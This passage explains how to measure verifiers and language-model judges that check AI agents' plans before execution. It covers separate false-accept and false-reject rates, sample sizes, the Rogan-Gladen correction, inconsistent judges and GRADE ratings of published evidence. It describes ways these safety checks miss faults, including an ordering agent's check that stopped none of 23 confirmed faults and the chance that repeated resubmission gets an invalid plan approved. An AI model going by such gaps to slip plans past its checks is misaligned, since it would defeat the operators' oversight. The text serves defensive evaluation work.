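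Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested a language model that judged whether recommended products existed in a shop's catalogue. Its total was only 4 percentage points off, even though it made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Evaluations therefore need to report false-accept and false-reject rates separately.

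### Results for each kind of defect

A single false-accept rate for all defects can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering agent's built-in judge could detect faults within a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It was much worse at detecting faults that show up only when several turns are compared, such as an order placed without a clear confirmation. In one batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 faults, none of which the automatic check had stopped.

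Part of the cause was how the judge was connected to the rest of the system. The judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the notes about unconfirmed orders under "brand voice". The check that could block a conversation did not use these scores. A test should therefore cover every step from the plan to the blocked lorry, not just the model's output. This is a small company's study of its own product, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

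Suppose the haulage company plants three kinds of defect and gets these results:

| Planted defect | Invalid plans | False accepts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry reaches B after the gate closes | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| The driver exceeds 4 h 30 without a full break | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| The plan has A's staff unload, but the driver has to | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 300 | 22 | 7.3% |

The 7.3% depends on the company planting equal numbers of each kind of error. If 60% of the planner's real errors are wrong assumptions about unloading and the rest are split equally between the other two kinds, the rate in use will be 0.2 × 0% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%. If 10% are wrong assumptions, 60% are late arrivals and 30% are breaches of the driving limit, the rate will be 2.6%.

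The mix of defects in real plans varies between planners. *PlanningBench* (2026) sorted the failed plans of several language models by their main fault. Wrong calculations or assignments made up 61% to 84% of the failures, depending on the model, and omitted constraints 4% to 20%. Hao and colleagues compared two planners. One, which builds its plans from a graph of compatible tools, never passed a tool's output to an incompatible tool, while the other sometimes did. A company therefore needs to label a sample of its own planner's plans to learn which defects to plant and how to weight them.

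### Scoring undecided verdicts

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* leaves undecided plans out of its scores, but a company needs to know what happens to all its plans. The table shows the paper's results recalculated over all plans, for the method in which a language model translates each plan and a model checker judges it. The calculation assumes that 57.6% of the plans were valid, a share implied by GPT-5's scores when it judged the same plans directly.

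| Undecided plans | GPT-4o: false accepts | GPT-4o: false rejects | GPT-5: false accepts | GPT-5: false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 40% | 54% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Blocked | 27% | 71% | 0.7% | 13% |
| Executed | 59% | 34% | 8% | 6% |

With GPT-5, false accepts are about as common when undecided plans are left out as when they are counted as blocked, but more than ten times as common if the company lets those plans run. The company should count undecided plans as accepted if it will run them and rejected if it will block them, and report how many were valid and how many were invalid.

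*VerifierBench* is stricter and counts a crash or timeout as an error on both valid and invalid cases. This makes sense for comparing programs because none can gain by failing to answer. But if the company blocks undecided plans, a crash on an invalid plan does no harm, and counting it as a false accept would overstate the risk.

### Asking the same judge again

A language model may give a different verdict when it reads the same plan again. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* measured this by having GPT-5-mini judge the same results three times, both for GPT-5.4 planning alone and for the paper's pipeline, in which GPT-5.4 writes PDDL for a classical planner. The table shows the success rates from the main experiment and, in brackets, the difference between the highest and lowest rates over the three judgings.

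| Tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 49.3% (10 points) | 100% (0 points) |
| Depots | 21.3% (6 points) | 90.0% (10 points) |
| Meetings | 85.3% (12 points) | 81.3% (8 points) |
| Calendars | 82.9% (5.2 points) | 85.3% (2 points) |

Across all seven task sets, the rate moved by an average of 6.8 points for GPT-5.4 alone and 3.7 points for the pipeline. The pipeline's lead on logistics and depots is far too large for the judge's inconsistency to explain. On meetings, GPT-5.4 alone leads by four points, but both scores moved by more than that, so the gap could easily be noise.

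These figures probably understate how many individual verdicts changed, because a plan whose verdict changes from "right" to "wrong" cancels out one whose verdict changes the other way. A company should record every verdict on every plan and not let a planner resubmit a rejected plan unchanged. If a judge approves an invalid plan at random 10% of the time, three submissions give that plan a 27% chance of approval.

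Repeated judging only measures consistency, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. The paper also warns that a judge may be unable to solve the task it is judging, in which case even a consistent verdict is worth little.

### How many invalid plans a claim needs

Suppose the verifier rejects every invalid plan in the test. Its false-accept rate may still be above zero, because the test may have been too small to include a plan that it would wrongly approve. If the true rate is *f* and the plans are independent, the chance of no false accepts among *n* invalid plans is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

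(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Invalid plans, all rejected | The false-accept rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the rule gives 30%, because it is rough for small tests) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To claim a false-accept rate below 1%, a company needs to test the verifier on about 300 invalid plans and have it reject all of them. If the verifier approves one, the company needs about 475 invalid plans with no other misses. The company should choose the number of plans before testing, because adding plans until the result looks good makes the claim unreliable.

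The ordering agent's automatic check stopped none of the 23 confirmed faults. Using the same rule, Zhang and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that it stops at most 13% of such faults.

The rule assumes that the plans are independent. Three hundred copies of one timetable with slightly different departure times are closer to one test than to 300, because the verifier will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, had a similar problem because its 65,704 pairs of comments came from only 82 papers. The researchers therefore estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole papers instead of single pairs. The haulage company could do the same with whole orders, keeping all the plans for one order together.

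### From rejections to invalid plans

Once the verifier is in use, the company sees how many plans it rejects but not how many are invalid. If the company knows both error rates, it can work this out. Let *i* be the share of invalid plans and *b* the false-reject rate. The verifier rejects a share 1 − *f* of the invalid plans and a share *b* of the valid ones, so the rejection rate is

*R* = *i*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *i*)*b*

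Solving for *i* gives

*i* = (*R* − *b*) / (1 − *f* − *b*)

Suppose the verifier rejects 25% of all plans, including 5% of valid plans (*b* = 0.05), and approves 10% of invalid ones (*f* = 0.1). Then the share of plans that are invalid is *i* = 0.20 / 0.85 = 23.5%. Out of 1,000 plans, about 235 are invalid, and the verifier rejects 212 of them along with 38 valid ones. It approves the other 23 or 24 invalid plans, which make up about 3% of the 750 plans it approves.

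Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying it to language-model judges, measuring their error rates on a labelled sample, and reporting a confidence interval for the result.

The correction fails if the error rates are poor estimates. If *R* is below *b*, the formula gives a negative share of invalid plans. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected figures for one catalogue were negative because one of the judge's error rates was based on only three labelled items. The correction is also useless for a verifier that approves everything, because *R* and *b* are then 0 and *f* is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero.

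The denominator, 1 − *f* − *b*, is Youden's J, which equals the normalised balanced accuracy on a scale up to 1 instead of 100. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies errors. If the measured rejection rate is off by 2 points, the estimate in the example moves by 2.4 points, but it would move by 10 points for a verifier with *f* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3.

### Agreement with another judge

Using a strong language model as the reference saves the expense of labelling hundreds of plans, but a high agreement rate can hide errors that the model and the verifier share. Suppose both treat unloading as a break and so approve the same 10 of 100 invalid plans. If they disagree on two of the others, they agree on 98%, but the verifier's false-accept rate is at least 10%. Rhodes found the same problem when testing COVER's checks against a language-model judge, and dropped agreement as a criterion.

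A verifier's agreement with human labels is better evidence of its reliability if people label independently of it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on the form people used to label items, and acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the judge. Experts should label plans before they see the verifier's answer.

### When to test again

A verifier's measured error rate applies only to the combination of planner, rules, model and software it was measured on. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B judge two smaller models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Its J was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, also did much worse on Gemma 3's answers, so the shared Gemma family doesn't explain the gap. When Fiedler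 used error rates measured on one model to correct the scores of both, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

A verifier's reliability can depend more on the model it runs on than on the agent it checks. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that inspects a computer after an agent has finished working on it. With the same design and the same agent, the verifier's F1 score for detecting unsafe work was 75.4 with GPT-5.6 Terra, 69.2 with Kimi K2.5 and 54.5 with Qwen3.5-9B. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the verifier, the score varied only between 71.4 and 75.4 across three different agents.

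Changing the software around a model can also change its score substantially. In *VerifierBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in the software common to all models and 66.2 in Anthropic's own Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. The cause is uncertain because these are single runs and the programs also used different reasoning settings. Still, a company's measurement of its verifier in one setup may not hold in another.

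When a rule changes, the test labels must be updated. If B starts closing at 12:30, the plan that leaves at 07:00 and arrives at 13:00 becomes invalid, but a verifier that approved it would still be scored as correct under the old label. If each test plan is stored with its facts, the rules and their dates, a program can recalculate most of the labels. When the planner is replaced, the test set also needs plans from the new one, which may make mistakes that the old one never made.

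### The safe success rate

The two error rates describe the verifier alone. A planner may use several attempts, and an executor may ignore the approved plan, so the company also needs a measure for the whole system. The safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly without breaking any rule, is one. Suppose the company uses it to compare three systems on the same 100 orders:

| System | Delivered lawfully | Delivered unlawfully | Not delivered | Safe success rate |
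|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Verifier with retries | 72 | 3 | 25 | 72% |
| Verifier that rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The system without a verifier delivers the most orders, and the one that rejects everything breaks the fewest rules. The safe success rate favours neither extreme. But it counts an unlawful delivery and a missed one as equally bad, so the company should still look at the separate columns.

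The rate also depends on which rules the evaluators check. Soteria's result of zero violations, for example, covers only its own formulas. Dantas and colleagues suggest reporting the safe success rate together with the share of applicable safety rules that the system can express and the delay that the system adds. They found no study that reports all three consistently on the same tasks.

Agents also score lower when they are judged on how they reached a decision. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses a fixed program to score whether agents gather the required evidence before taking a consequential action. The best agent, built on a Claude 5 model, succeeded in 97.7% of the cases where only its final decision counted. In the four groups of cases where it also had to meet every condition along the way, it succeeded in 60% to 66%. The groups may differ in other ways, so the stricter scoring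 may not explain the whole gap.

### How strong the published evidence is

Few published studies meet these standards. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 and judged six to have a low risk of bias, 14 a moderate risk and 12 a high risk. The other six made no testable claim about verification. They then rated the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine that grades certainty as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. A claim starts at High and loses a level for each of four weaknesses: poor study design or reporting, conflicting results, tasks too far from real use, and too little data.

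| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 16 agents, 2,000 cases | Moderate |
| Over 90% of the temporal-logic formulas that language models write are well formed | At least four studies | Moderate |
| Only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL are correct | One benchmark | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains | Two studies | Very Low |
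| Static checks find structural defects in workflows in under a second | One study, 18 workflows | Very Low |
| Probabilistic monitoring warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | One study | Very Low |
| Blocking actions lowers the safe success rate | One study | Very Low |
| Self-criticism improves a model's plans by about 20% | One study | Very Low |
| 86% of proofs succeed when language models work with Dafny | One study | Very Low |

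Seven of the nine claims have the lowest rating, and neither of the other two shows that plan verifiers work. One is about how unsafe agents are, and the other is about whether formulas are well formed. A well-formed formula may still not mean what its author intended. The second claim also rests partly on three papers about translation in general. When three of the survey's authors repeated the screening in September 2026, all three judged those papers to be outside the survey's scope.

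The ratings are, if anything, generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, and from there a single weakness would lower the two Moderate claims to Very Low as well. The repeated search also found ten earlier studies that the survey had missed and that all three authors would have included, so some claims may have more support than the table shows.

To raise the ratings, Dantas and colleagues call for researchers to release their code, use fixed model versions, run each experiment several times, and report confidence intervals. They also want several laboratories to run the same tasks independently, in settings closer to real use.
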